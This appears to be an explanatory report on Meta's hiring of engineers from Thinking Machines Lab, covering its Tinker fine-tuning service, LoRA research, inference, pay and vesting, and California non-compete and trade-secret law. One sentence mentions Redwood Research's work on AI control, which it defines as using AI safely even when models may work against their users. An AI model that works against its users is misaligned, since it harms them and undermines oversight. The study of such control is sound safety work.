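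LoRA reduces computation by less. For a square matrix with $N$ rows, full fine-tuning takes about $3N^2$ multiplications per token: $N^2$ to compute the output, $N^2$ to pass the error back to earlier layers, and $N^2$ to find the gradients for $W$. LoRA skips the last $N^2$ and adds $6Nr$ for the two thin matrices. With 4,096 rows and rank 32, LoRA takes 68% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

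### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

The startup published *LoRA Without Regret* at the end of September 2025, days before it launched a service that offered only LoRA. The company therefore had a commercial interest in finding that LoRA was good enough. The study's suggested citation names chief scientist John Schulman and the company as a whole, so it doesn't show whether anyone Meta later hired worked on the study.

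The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models using LoRA, with ranks from 1 to 512, and compared them with full fine-tuning. They tried a range of learning rates in every condition. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters. LoRA works best at a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does, so a comparison that uses the same rate for both is unfair to LoRA. An early manual, Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation*, recommended a rate 20 to 100 times higher, depending on the model's size, but the current one recommends ten times. The researchers have no adequate theory for why the ratio should be ten.

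For supervised training they used two public datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. High-rank LoRA learned about as well as full fine-tuning at every stage. Low-rank LoRA did too until it ran out of capacity, then learned more slowly. The manual's rough rule is therefore that the add-on should have at least as many parameters as the training answers have tokens. LoRA's performance also fell more than full fine-tuning's when each step used a very large batch of examples, and raising the rank did not help.

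The placement of the add-ons also mattered. The 2021 LoRA paper recommended putting them only in the attention layers, the parts of a model that relate the words in a text to one another. In the new study, they worked much better in the other main type of layer, which holds most of the model's parameters. An attention-only add-on with 250 million parameters did worse than one with 240 million in the other layers, so size alone did not explain the difference.

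The most surprising result was that rank 1 was enough for reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to how little information reinforcement learning provides. A supervised example provides information with every token, while a graded answer may yield only one bit, right or wrong. Their experiment on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each, could supply at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 add-on to Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to hold that information. The argument depends on the type of reinforcement learning, since other algorithms might extract more from each attempt. The experiments covered only mathematics problems with checkable answers and used models of about 8 billion parameters, far smaller than many Tinker now offers.

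Later tests mostly support the study. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* used Qwen3-4B and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small datasets, again with a learning rate about ten times higher. In its *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, gives instructions for repeating the experiments. The newsletter The Kaitchup was more cautious about the rank-1 result, writing in *Tiny Recursive Models for Very Specific Problems* that it "seems to partially hold" in Hugging Face's test on a different small model.

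Baseten (2025), a company that sells computing for AI models, tested LoRA on writing up clinical notes. At 30,000 examples (about 30 million output tokens), ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning, while ranks 8 and above still matched it. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, the manual's rule would give a rank of about 11, so the rule looks roughly right here, if slightly conservative.

LoRA is still not a substitute for the initial training that gives a model its general knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab agrees with earlier researchers that LoRA does worse on very large datasets. A company such as Meta, which trains its own models from scratch, would have to do most of that training another way.

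### Keeping the machines busy

Sharing one model among customers creates a scheduling problem, because their programs send requests at different times and in different amounts. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* describes how Tinker solves this by assigning each training run to a pool of machines that work in step. In every cycle, the pool processes whatever requests are waiting, often for several customers' add-ons at once. If one customer's program pauses to grade answers, the others' requests keep the chips busy.

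The arrangement favours total work done over the speed of any single request. A customer with a tiny batch waits as long as one with a large batch, though the company charges only for the computing each uses. A program that waits for the result of `forward_backward` before calling `optim_step` misses a cycle, so one training step takes three cycles instead of the one it would take if both calls were sent together. Thinking Machines' *Async and Futures*, from an early version of the manual, puts a cycle at about ten seconds, so this mistake would have added about 20 seconds to every step.

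Machines also break down. If each of 1,000 machines failed on average once every three years, the cluster would have about one failure a day, and a single failure can halt a run when every machine holds part of the model. Engineers usually save the run's state regularly so that they can replace the broken machine and continue from the last save. The startup says that Tinker handles hardware failures without any action from the customer, and that its software retries requests that fail for temporary reasons. It asks customers not to add their own time limits, because cancelling and repeating requests adds load to an already busy system.

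Reinforcement learning poses a subtler problem when one piece of software, the sampler, generates the answers and another trains the model on them. Both use the same parameters, but small differences in how they order and round their calculations can give slightly different probabilities for the same token. In effect, the model then trains on answers from a slightly different model, which can make training unstable. Tinker corrects for this by recording the probability $q$ at which the sampler chose each token, computing the training software's probability $p$, and multiplying the token's score by $p/q$. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the training software gives it 0.25, its score counts 1.25 times as much.

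Tinker's calls are easier to copy than the system behind them. Fireworks AI, which sells similar computing services, has customers install Tinker's software packages to use Fireworks' own training system. AgentScope's *Chat Supervised Fine-Tuning (SFT)* runs nearly the same code on TuFT, a Tinker-like server, using just two Nvidia chips.

### Users, models and prices

Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker as a free private trial on 1 October 2025, according to *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker* (Crouse, 2025). The company named four early users in its announcement. A Princeton team trained models to prove mathematical theorems, and a Stanford chemistry group fine-tuned one for chemistry problems. Berkeley researchers tested their own reinforcement learning method, in which several AI agents use tools. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a model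 on tasks in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against their users. Tinker suited these groups well because they knew how to write training algorithms and it left that work to them.

SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) reports that the waiting list ended on 12 December 2025. The same update, described in Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, added Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, and models that accept images. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that customers have also been able to fine-tune Inkling, the startup's own model, since July 2026.

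By late 2026 the list included models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Nvidia and OpenAI. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* gives prices per million tokens. The prices below apply to the shortest maximum text length available for each model.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Price to generate | Price to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $25.00 | $32.00 |
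| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 975 billion | 41 billion | $4.68 | $5.61 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | 594 billion | 17 billion | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | 27 billion | $5.60 | $4.10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | $0.45 | $0.40 |

Most of these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the company bases its prices on that smaller number, not on total size. Inkling 2 Small is 22 times the size of Qwen3.8-27B but costs less than half as much to train. Experiments can be very cheap. Generating the 128 answers in one step of the reinforcement learning tutorial, at up to 256 tokens each, would cost less than three cents with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B-Base.

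Tinker offered several of Meta's Llama models at first, but the startup retired them in June 2026, along with many older models from other companies.

### Inference, Lu's reported specialty

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Every chatbot reply requires it, and so does every `sample` call in Tinker. The model first reads the whole prompt, and can process many of its tokens at once. It then writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it.

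The second stage is slow mainly because the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory for every token. Qwen3.8-27B, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up 54 billion bytes. A chip that reads 3 trillion bytes a second would need 18 milliseconds to read them all, which limits a single user to about 55 tokens a second. But the same pass can produce the next token for dozens of other users, so serving many people together costs much less per person. Tinker's prices reflect the difference between the stages. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it charges $6 per million prompt tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

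Inference engineers try to get more answers from the same chips. They can store a model's parameters in fewer bytes, reuse work already done on a repeated prompt, or group requests to keep the chips busy. But larger groups can make each user wait longer, even as total output rises, and storing parameters in fewer bytes can make the answers worse. In a chat product, better inference means quicker replies and lower computing costs, and the savings grow with the number of users.

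Slow inference also delays reinforcement learning, because the model must write its answers before they can be graded. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, learned from about 5.3 million answers. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, the model would have written 5.3 billion tokens, and reasoning models' answers are often much longer. The startup's researchers capped answers at 8,192 tokens in their largest reinforcement learning experiments to save time, although longer reasoning might have improved the results. The manual invites customers to email the company if slow sampling is seriously delaying their training. Sail Research offers a workaround by generating the answers on its own machines while Tinker does the training.

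If Yinghai Lu specializes in inference, Lu's skills would be useful to the engineers who run Meta's chatbot and to those who train its models.

### What the skills could be worth to Meta

Thinking Machines Lab has published much of what it learned, including its LoRA study and a free collection of training programs. Other companies have already built systems that work much like Tinker, so Meta could have learned how Tinker's calls work without hiring Gross.

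Running such a system is harder to learn from a manual, and on thousands of chips even small improvements are valuable. If better scheduling let Meta do the same work with 5% less computing, it would save $50 million on every billion dollars it spent on computing. This example is hypothetical, since no figures are available for what any of these recruits has saved Meta, but it shows why a large company might pay a great deal for someone who can make its chips slightly more productive.

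Tinker is closer to some of Meta's work than to the rest. Reinforcement learning on a large model requires fast sampling, reliable recovery and consistent probabilities, with or without LoRA. Gross's experience with customers' programs would also help if Meta wanted to offer a fine-tuning service, but nothing reported about the hires suggests that it does.

Less is known about the other two recruits. Mark Jen's work at the startup has received little coverage. More than one researcher is named Tianyi Zhang, and it is unclear which one Meta hired. Gross and Lu may now be working on something different, perhaps internal tools or a product Meta has not announced.

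## What could Meta offer that the startup could not?

As far as anyone has reported, Joshua Gross, Mark Jen, Yinghai Lu and Tianyi Zhang have not publicly explained why they moved, and their pay at Meta is unknown, so any account of their motives is a guess. Meta could pay people in cash and publicly traded shares. The startup paid good salaries, but the large rewards it could offer were in shares that employees could not easily sell.

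### The reported packages

The largest figure is the $1.5 billion that Meta reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch in the summer of 2025. According to Siegler's *Meta's 'Anti-Godfather' Offers*, Wired first reported that someone at the startup had received an offer of more than $1 billion, and the Wall Street Journal identified Tulloch a few days later. The Journal's sources described a package of about $1 billion that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years, but only with top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price. Over six years, the $1.5 billion would have averaged $250 million a year.

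Meta called this description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that any package depended on the stock rising. That point does not contradict the Journal, which had attached the same condition to its top figure. For example, if Meta had offered Tulloch shares worth $1 billion, a 50% rise in the price would have made them worth $1.5 billion. Meta may have been disputing the size of the award or the bonuses, but its quoted reply did not include a figure.

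Tulloch turned that offer down. He joined Meta in October 2025 on terms that neither side has disclosed. The Next Web mistook the rejected offer for his pay when it wrote in April 2026 that he left the startup with a package "reportedly worth $1.5 billion over six years" and might be the most expensive hire in the industry's history. NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed* reported when he joined that it was not publicly known whether the new terms resembled the old ones. Axios' *Behind the scenes* reported that the new package was smaller but gave no amount. The $1.5 billion figure came from the Journal, which still described his pay as undisclosed in September 2026, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026).

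By then Tulloch was leaving Meta after about eleven months. Even under the six-year offer he had refused, he would have received at most about $230 million in that time if Meta had paid in equal instalments, though it could have paid more at the start.

The evidence is better for a package that someone accepted. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had cofounded a small startup called Vercept, reportedly refused $125 million from Meta, then accepted about $250 million after meeting Mark Zuckerberg. Storyboard18, citing the New York Times, reports that the package was in stock and cash over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year. If Deitke received the full $100 million that year, the other three years would average about $50 million each. Meta also reportedly gave Ruoming Pang, who had managed AI work at Apple, a package worth $200 million.

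Such figures are a poor guide to what Meta paid an engineer like Gross. Sam Altman claimed in June 2025 that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest", as Shibu (2025) reported in *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*. Bosworth had reason to rebut a rival's claim, but he also acknowledged that Meta was filling a small number of leadership roles and that those people "do command a premium", as Garry Lu (2025) reported in *The Aussie Engineer Who Turned Down Mark Zuckerberg's $1.5 Billion Job Offer*.

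TechCrunch's *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain*, written just after the April hires, describes Meta's usual packages for AI researchers as "seven figures, no strings attached". That range, $1 million to $10 million, is probably a better starting point for estimating the four recruits' packages than Tulloch's offer. Gross leads engineering teams, so he may have received more.

Thinking Machines Lab's salaries are easier to find. *Careers at Thinking Machines Lab*, a job board run by the startup's lead investor, a16z, listed most of its research and engineering posts at $350,000 to $475,000 a year in September 2026. Two jobs on Tinker had the same upper limit, and an engineering manager could earn $500,000. The startup was already paying about this much in its first months. *This New AI Startup Led By a Former OpenAI Exec Is Offering* (Shibu, 2025) cites federal visa filings that show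 three technical employees earning $450,000 and a fourth earning $500,000.

Deitke's reported package averages about 130 times the top of the startup's usual advertised salary range, but the comparison is unfair to the startup because only Deitke's figure includes shares.

### Cash, shares and vesting

An employee can spend a salary or cash bonus at once, and its value doesn't depend on how well the company does later. Shares in a listed company such as Meta can rise or fall, but their owner can look up the price and usually sell them within days. The owner of shares in a private startup may have to wait years for the company to list on a stock exchange, find a buyer or arrange a sale of employees' shares, and the company may fail first. At Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati also had enough votes to block a sale of the company.

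Some companies give employees stock options instead of shares. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, so it is worth using only if the share price ends up above the fixed price.

Employees usually come to own an award of company shares in stages, a process known as vesting, and normally lose any unvested shares if they leave. Meta's annual share awards vest every three months over four years, according to Stocktwits, which cites a Financial Times report. If the share price stayed the same, a $1.6 million award would therefore arrive in 16 instalments of $100,000. Employees receive a new award each year, so those who stay for a long time may have several vesting at once. These awards make up most of a typical Meta employee's pay, but the Financial Times found that Meta had cut them by 10% for tens of thousands of staff.

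Meta used a faster vesting schedule for some of the AI researchers it most wanted, which made their shares nearly as good as cash. Fortune (2025) reported packages of up to $300 million over four years, often including shares that vested immediately. Kahn and Goldman write that Meta and Google sometimes let researchers turn shares into cash within months.

*Meta's New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance* (Chen and Yu, 2026) also describes awards to Bosworth and other senior executives that make their largest payments only if Meta's market value reaches ambitious targets. An executive could stay for the full period and still miss those payments. The reports do not explain whether the $1.5 billion offer to Tulloch had formal targets like these or assumed that ordinary shares would become much more valuable.

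### A hypothetical stake

Nobody has published how many shares the startup gave Gross, Jen, Lu or Zhang. A hypothetical early engineer with 0.5% of the company would have had a stake worth $60 million on paper when investors valued the company at $12 billion. If the stake vested evenly over 48 months, $16.25 million of it at that valuation would have vested after 13 months, roughly the time between the startup's launch and Gross's first month at Meta.

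The next table shows how the value changes with the company's valuation. The last row uses $40 billion, the valuation Murati was discussing with investors later in 2026, well after the April hires.

| Company's valuation | Whole stake | Vested after 13 months | Still to vest | Vesting per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $12 billion | $60 million | $16.25 million | $43.75 million | $15 million |
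| $40 billion | $200 million | about $54 million | about $146 million | $50 million |

These amounts ignore tax and dilution. Dilution happens when a company issues new shares, usually to investors or new staff, so each existing share represents a smaller part of the company. If dilution had reduced every earlier stake by a tenth, the vested part would be worth about $49 million instead of $54 million at a $40 billion valuation.

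The paper value may also be too high because startup investors often have the right to get their money back first when the company is sold. If Murati's investors have that right and a buyer paid only $2 billion, they could take all of it and leave the employees with nothing.

An engineer who leaves for Meta would normally keep the vested shares, so the choice depends mainly on how the unvested shares compare with Meta's offer. Suppose Meta offers $20 million a year more than the startup's salary, in cash and listed shares, or about $58 million over the remaining 35 months. If the startup's valuation stays at $12 billion, the unvested shares are worth less than $44 million and leaving pays better. At $40 billion, they are worth about $146 million, and leaving would cost the engineer about $88 million. The two choices are equal at a valuation of $16 billion.

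The engineer has to decide without knowing the future valuation. If there were a 40% chance of a $40 billion valuation and a 60% chance of the shares becoming worthless, the unvested shares would be worth about $58 million on average, the same as Meta's offer. Many people would still choose Meta, because a payment they can count on is more useful than a gamble with the same average.

An engineer with 0.5% of the startup would have shares vesting at $15 million a year even at the old valuation, so an offer of "seven figures" a year would not be enough on its own. The engineer would have to think the startup was worth much less than investors had paid, or want to leave for other reasons. If the stake were 0.05%, the shares would vest at only $1.5 million a year, which Meta could easily beat. Zhang was not on the founding team and probably held a smaller stake than the other three, so Meta may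 have needed to offer less.

Vesting could also help explain why Murati's staff refused Meta in the summer of 2025 and several accepted early the next year. Many startups have a one-year "cliff", where no shares vest for the first twelve months and then a quarter vest at once. If Thinking Machines Lab used one, people who had joined at its launch in February 2025 would have lost all their shares by leaving that summer. From February 2026 they could have left with a quarter of them. Christian Gibson and Noah Shpak moved that month, and Gross followed in March. These dates fit a cliff, but they fit the trouble in January just as well, and the startup's vesting terms are not public. A cliff would not have kept everyone, since Tulloch left after about eight months.

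### Reasons other than pay

Kahn and Goldman give the fullest discussion of why people left the startup, though they were writing in January 2026 about employees going to OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with people at the startup told them the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". This account is second-hand and concerns different moves, but the financial argument would apply even more strongly to Meta, whose shares were already publicly traded. Kahn and Goldman note that OpenAI was still only talking about a listing.

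Computing power may have mattered too. Researchers need many chips to test ideas, and Kahn and Goldman suggest that young labs may struggle to get them because Nvidia prioritises its biggest buyers. Meta planned to spend between $115 billion and $135 billion in 2026 on data centres and other long-lived equipment, roughly ten times investors' valuation of the startup. That does not mean a Meta engineer could use ten times as many chips, because Meta has far more researchers and needs some of its chips to answer users' questions. A startup with few customers can give most of its chips to research.

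The startup's position was improving by the time news of the April hires came out. It already had a partnership with Nvidia, and on 21 April it announced a multibillion-dollar deal for Google's cloud computing, with access to Nvidia's GB300 chips. Gross had started at Meta before the announcement, though people inside the startup may have known for some time that a deal was coming.

An engineer's work could also reach many more people at Meta. Muse Spark runs the assistant in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, while Tinker's users are mostly developers and researchers. An engineer who makes models answer faster at Meta would improve products that billions of people use. If Yinghai Lu does specialise in inference, this could have been an attraction.

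Kahn and Goldman's source described frustration among some employees over the startup's product direction, but added that the company had recently resolved the problem. The startup released its own open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*. Employees deciding in March whether to leave could not have known how the model would turn out, though they presumably knew that the company was working on one. Frustration over product direction seems less likely to explain Gross's move, since he had worked on the one product the company had released by then.

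Murati dismissed Barret Zoph in January. The dismissal and the dispute over the reasons for it may also have unsettled people who weren't involved, especially those with years of vesting left. None of the reporting connects Gross, Jen, Lu or Zhang to the dispute.

Finally, Gross, Jen and Lu had worked at Meta before, which made the move less risky, though the AI division had changed a great deal since 2025. PYMNTS's *Meta Taps Thinking Machines Co-Founder to Boost AI Expertise* reports that Tulloch spent 11 years at Meta before leaving in 2023. Greg Brockman of OpenAI later said that money had kept Tulloch at Facebook in 2016. Familiarity and pay may both have helped bring him back.

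### Why someone might stay

The best financial reason to stay was that the shares could still become much more valuable. TechCrunch noted that the startup's $12 billion valuation was small beside those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so an early employee had more to gain if it succeeded. The later talks at a $40 billion valuation partly support this. But PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation* notes that Murati had hoped for more than $50 billion in late 2025. A higher valuation also doesn't by itself let employees sell their shares.

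The startup was also small, with about 140 employees in April 2026, so one engineer could have far more influence there than in a division of thousands. The startup published its training methods and some of its software, whereas Meta had just released a closed model. Anyone who wanted other researchers to read and use their work had a reason to prefer Murati's company.

Meta had its own problems. It was about to lay off 8,000 people, mainly in Reality Labs, which makes its headsets and glasses, and in recruiting, sales and operations. AI engineers were less likely to lose their jobs, but Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, warned in January that many of those still at Meta "will leave". LeCun was not a neutral source, since he had fallen out with the company and was starting a rival. Still, recruits could reasonably worry about joining a company that had reorganised its AI teams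 so often.

Some people already earning Meta's pay chose the startup. Piotr Dollár, a research director who had spent 11 years at Meta, joined Murati's technical staff. Weiyao Wang followed in April 2026 after eight years at Meta, his first employer after college. After so long at Meta, both presumably had several years of share awards still vesting, which they would normally have lost by leaving.

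## Could Thinking Machines Lab have stopped the moves?

Thinking Machines Lab almost certainly could not have stopped the moves through the courts, because it is based in San Francisco and California does not let employers prevent their staff from leaving for a competitor. The startup could have sued if someone had taken its code or confidential plans to Meta, but nobody has reported that. Otherwise it could only try to persuade people to stay, mainly through pay and the unvested shares they would lose by leaving.

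### Non-compete agreements

A non-compete agreement is an employee's promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. Most American states enforce reasonable ones, but California has refused to since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), voids every contract that restrains someone from practising a lawful profession, with a few exceptions. An amendment that took effect in January 2024 directs courts to strike down non-competes in employment "no matter how narrowly tailored", so even a promise not to join Meta for one month would be void.

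The section also covers contracts that the restrained person never signed. If Mira Murati and Mark Zuckerberg had agreed not to hire each other's engineers, the engineers could have challenged that agreement too.

A void clause can still frighten an employee who does not know the law, and two newer sections address this. The first, *Business and Professions Code section 16600.1* (Public.Law), makes it unlawful to put a non-compete in an employment contract. Employers with existing clauses had until 14 February 2024 to tell each affected employee in writing that the clauses were void. Thinking Machines Lab launched a year after that deadline, so the ban applied to its first contracts. According to Vaquill AI's guide to the law (2026), the civil penalty is up to $2,500 per violation. For the 29 people named at the launch, that would come to up to $72,500, which a startup with $2 billion could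 easily pay.

Section 16600.5 is a stronger deterrent. An employer breaks the law just by trying to enforce a void clause, wherever the employee signed it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*. An employee who sues and wins can recover damages and legal fees from the employer.

In June 2026, the North Carolina Business Court held BioSkryb, a biotechnology company in the state, liable for trying to enforce a former cofounder's promises not to recruit its employees or solicit its customers for one year. BioSkryb had removed the cofounder, Jason West, two years earlier, and sued him for breaking those promises after he started a new company. West's contracts specified California law, so he countersued under section 16600.5. BioSkryb dropped its own claims but was still liable for having tried to enforce the promises, as *Liability Knows No Borders* (2026)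 explains. The court has yet to decide the damages. If Thinking Machines Lab had tried to enforce similar promises against Joshua Gross, it would probably have had to pay his legal fees.

Google DeepMind, based in London, can use non-competes, an option that Murati's company lacked. English courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. The Next Web reports that DeepMind uses clauses of six to twelve months and pays people their full salary while they wait. Someone who left on those terms in March 2026 could not have started at Meta until September at the earliest. Thinking Machines Lab could have afforded to pay seven founding members for a year, which would come to about $3.3 million at $475,000 each, the top of its usual salary range.

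A paid wait delays a move but gives nobody a reason to stay, and DeepMind has still been losing people. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Of those who had left in the previous year, 21% went to Meta. The figures cover DeepMind's staff worldwide, so they do not isolate the effect of the British clauses, and more people might have left without those clauses.

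Britain may soon shorten or ban non-compete clauses. A government paper in November 2025 set out several options, including a complete ban, according to Mondaq's *The Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform of non-compete clauses*. The Competition and Markets Authority backed a ban for people below a salary threshold and a time limit for those above it. The government's version of that option set the limit at three months, which would shorten DeepMind's clauses from a reported six to twelve months.

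### Promises not to recruit former colleagues

Once at Meta, Andrew Tulloch was well placed to advise the company on which former colleagues to approach, though nobody has reported that he did. Employers often try to prevent this by having staff promise not to recruit former colleagues for a year or so after leaving.

California courts used to enforce promises not to recruit a former employer's staff. WSGR's *Employee Non-Solicitation Agreements in California* (2019), a law firm's briefing, traces how that changed. In *Loral v. Moyes* (1985), a court upheld a former executive's promise not to raid his old company's staff. It reasoned that the staff could still apply to the executive's new company and had lost only the chance to be contacted first. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court rejected the argument that a narrow enough restraint on someone's work is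 acceptable. But it did not rule on promises not to recruit, because the employee had not challenged that part of the contract.

The gap lasted ten years, until *AMN Healthcare v. Aya Healthcare Services* (2018). In that case, an appeal court voided a promise made by four people who had left one travel-nurse agency for another, and doubted that *Loral* had survived *Edwards*. The four recruited nurses for a living, so the promise stopped them from doing their jobs, though it would not stop an AI engineer from doing theirs. In January 2019, however, a federal judge in another case reversed her own earlier decision and followed the ruling, which she did not think was limited to professional recruiters. Crowell's *A Nail in the Coffin?* (2019) describes another federal ruling that year with the same result.

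None of these later rulings came from the state's Supreme Court, so some doubt remains. But a startup would be unwise to rely on such a promise, because trying to enforce it could be expensive. It would have a better case against someone who recruited colleagues for a rival while still working for the startup, because employees owe their employer a duty of loyalty until they leave. Nothing reported about the April moves suggests that anyone did this.

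### Skills, secrets and code

California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protect information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue anyone who obtains it improperly, or who uses or reveals it without permission. A new employer can also be liable if it uses a secret that it knew, or should have known, someone had taken.

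Much of what Gross knew about Tinker was not secret, because the startup had published a manual, tutorials and its study of LoRA. Engineers can also use their general skills at Meta, such as knowing how to keep a large pool of chips busy. The startup's unpublished source code and its plans for unreleased models are secret, and an employee who copied those files before leaving would risk a lawsuit.

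If an engineer memorised an unpublished training recipe and wrote it out again at Meta, the recipe could still be a trade secret, but the startup would find the theft much harder to prove without a record of copied files. Courts have sometimes treated knowledge of failed experiments as a trade secret too. That knowledge is even harder to protect, because an engineer who has seen a particular mixture of training data ruin a run cannot forget it and is unlikely to suggest that mixture at Meta.

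A court will not block a move on suspicion alone. In some states, an employer can ask a court to stop a move by arguing that a person taking a very similar job will inevitably use the employer's secrets. California courts reject this argument, and under the federal act, a judge cannot bar someone from a job merely because of what that person knows.

Calling information confidential does not make it a trade secret. AMN claimed that its nurses' identities and contact details were trade secrets, but Aya already knew them, according to Midpage's summary of *AMN Healthcare, Inc. v. Aya* (2018). The court found that an internal email AMN relied on was too general to have economic value. It also refused to let AMN restrain former employees with a confidentiality agreement that covered non-secret information.

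### xAI's suit against OpenAI

In the AI case closest to Thinking Machines Lab's position, Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, and that Lin found this did not amount to misconduct by OpenAI.

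Lin let xAI try again, and its next complaint centred on one former senior engineer, Xuechen Li. Lin dismissed it on 15 June. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential about xAI's chatbot, Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Lin also held that asking a new recruit to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. She did not allow a third attempt, and no appeal seems to have been reported since.

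xAI had sued the engineer, Li, separately, and the FBI was investigating whether Li had stolen trade secrets. A lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* said in February that Li's answers in the civil case could help the criminal one, while silence could count against Li in the civil case. A recruit who takes files may therefore be in far more trouble than the company that hires them.

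Lin's decisions do not bind other judges, but they indicate that for a case against Meta, Thinking Machines Lab would have needed to identify a particular secret and show that Meta had knowingly obtained or used it. Seven founding members leaving for the same company would not have been enough.

No such claim has appeared in coverage of the April hires. The Next Web calls them a "talent raid" but mentions no lawsuit and does not accuse anyone of taking confidential material. The startup could have sent a lawyer's letter or begun private arbitration without the public knowing.

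### Three ways to get a startup's staff

Murati had refused Meta's approach in 2025, but Meta could also have proposed a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company pays to use a startup's technology and hires its leaders without buying the business. Nvidia made such a deal with the chip startup Groq in December 2025. It paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's chip designs and many of its key employees, according to a letter to Nvidia from US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026). A non-exclusive licence leaves the startup free to license the same technology to others.

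Both kinds of deal need the startup's consent, but a company can hire people one by one without it, and the startup and its investors then get nothing in return.

| | Buying the company | Licence-and-hire deal | Hiring people one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is paid | The shareholders, including staff who own shares | The startup, for the licence, and the people hired | Only the people hired |
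| What the buyer gets | The whole business, including its code and any staff who stay | The right to use the technology, plus chosen staff | Chosen staff, with no right to the startup's code |
| What happens to investors | They receive their part of the price | They may receive some of the licence fee, and usually keep their shares | They receive nothing and keep their shares |
| What happens to remaining staff | They join the buyer or lose their jobs | They stay at a company that has lost its leaders | They stay and must cover for or replace those who left |
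| US merger review | Yes, if the deal is large enough | Disputed, and depends on the terms | Normally none |

Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) explains that California's ban on non-competes has an exception when someone sells all or nearly all of a business, including its goodwill (the value of its name and customer relationships). If Meta had bought Thinking Machines Lab, it could therefore have asked Murati, as a selling owner, to promise not to start a rival. It could not simply have put the same promise in every engineer's new employment contract. In one case, a court refused to enforce such a clause because it did not protect the goodwill the buyer had paid for.

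Meta's hiring from Virtue AI in June 2026 was closer to a group deal. Virtue makes tools that test companies' AI systems for weaknesses and block unsafe behaviour. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reports that cofounders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo joined Meta Superintelligence Labs with other members of their team. Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR. Meta did not disclose the terms, so it is unclear whether the company paid for a licence or gave Virtue's investors anything.

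In March, Meta had also hired the founders and team of Dreamer, a startup that helped people build AI agents. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026) reports that Dreamer's investors were due to get money back. Nobody has reported a payment to Thinking Machines Lab or its backers. People left the lab over several months, and Murati stayed.

### What the competition authorities have done

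Companies planning a large merger in the United States must first notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. The threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). Mondaq's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* explains that the rule covers purchases of assets, voting shares or control of a business. An ordinary job offer is none of these, however large the salary. Meta's $14.3 billion stake in Scale AI carried no votes, so it was not a purchase of voting shares either.

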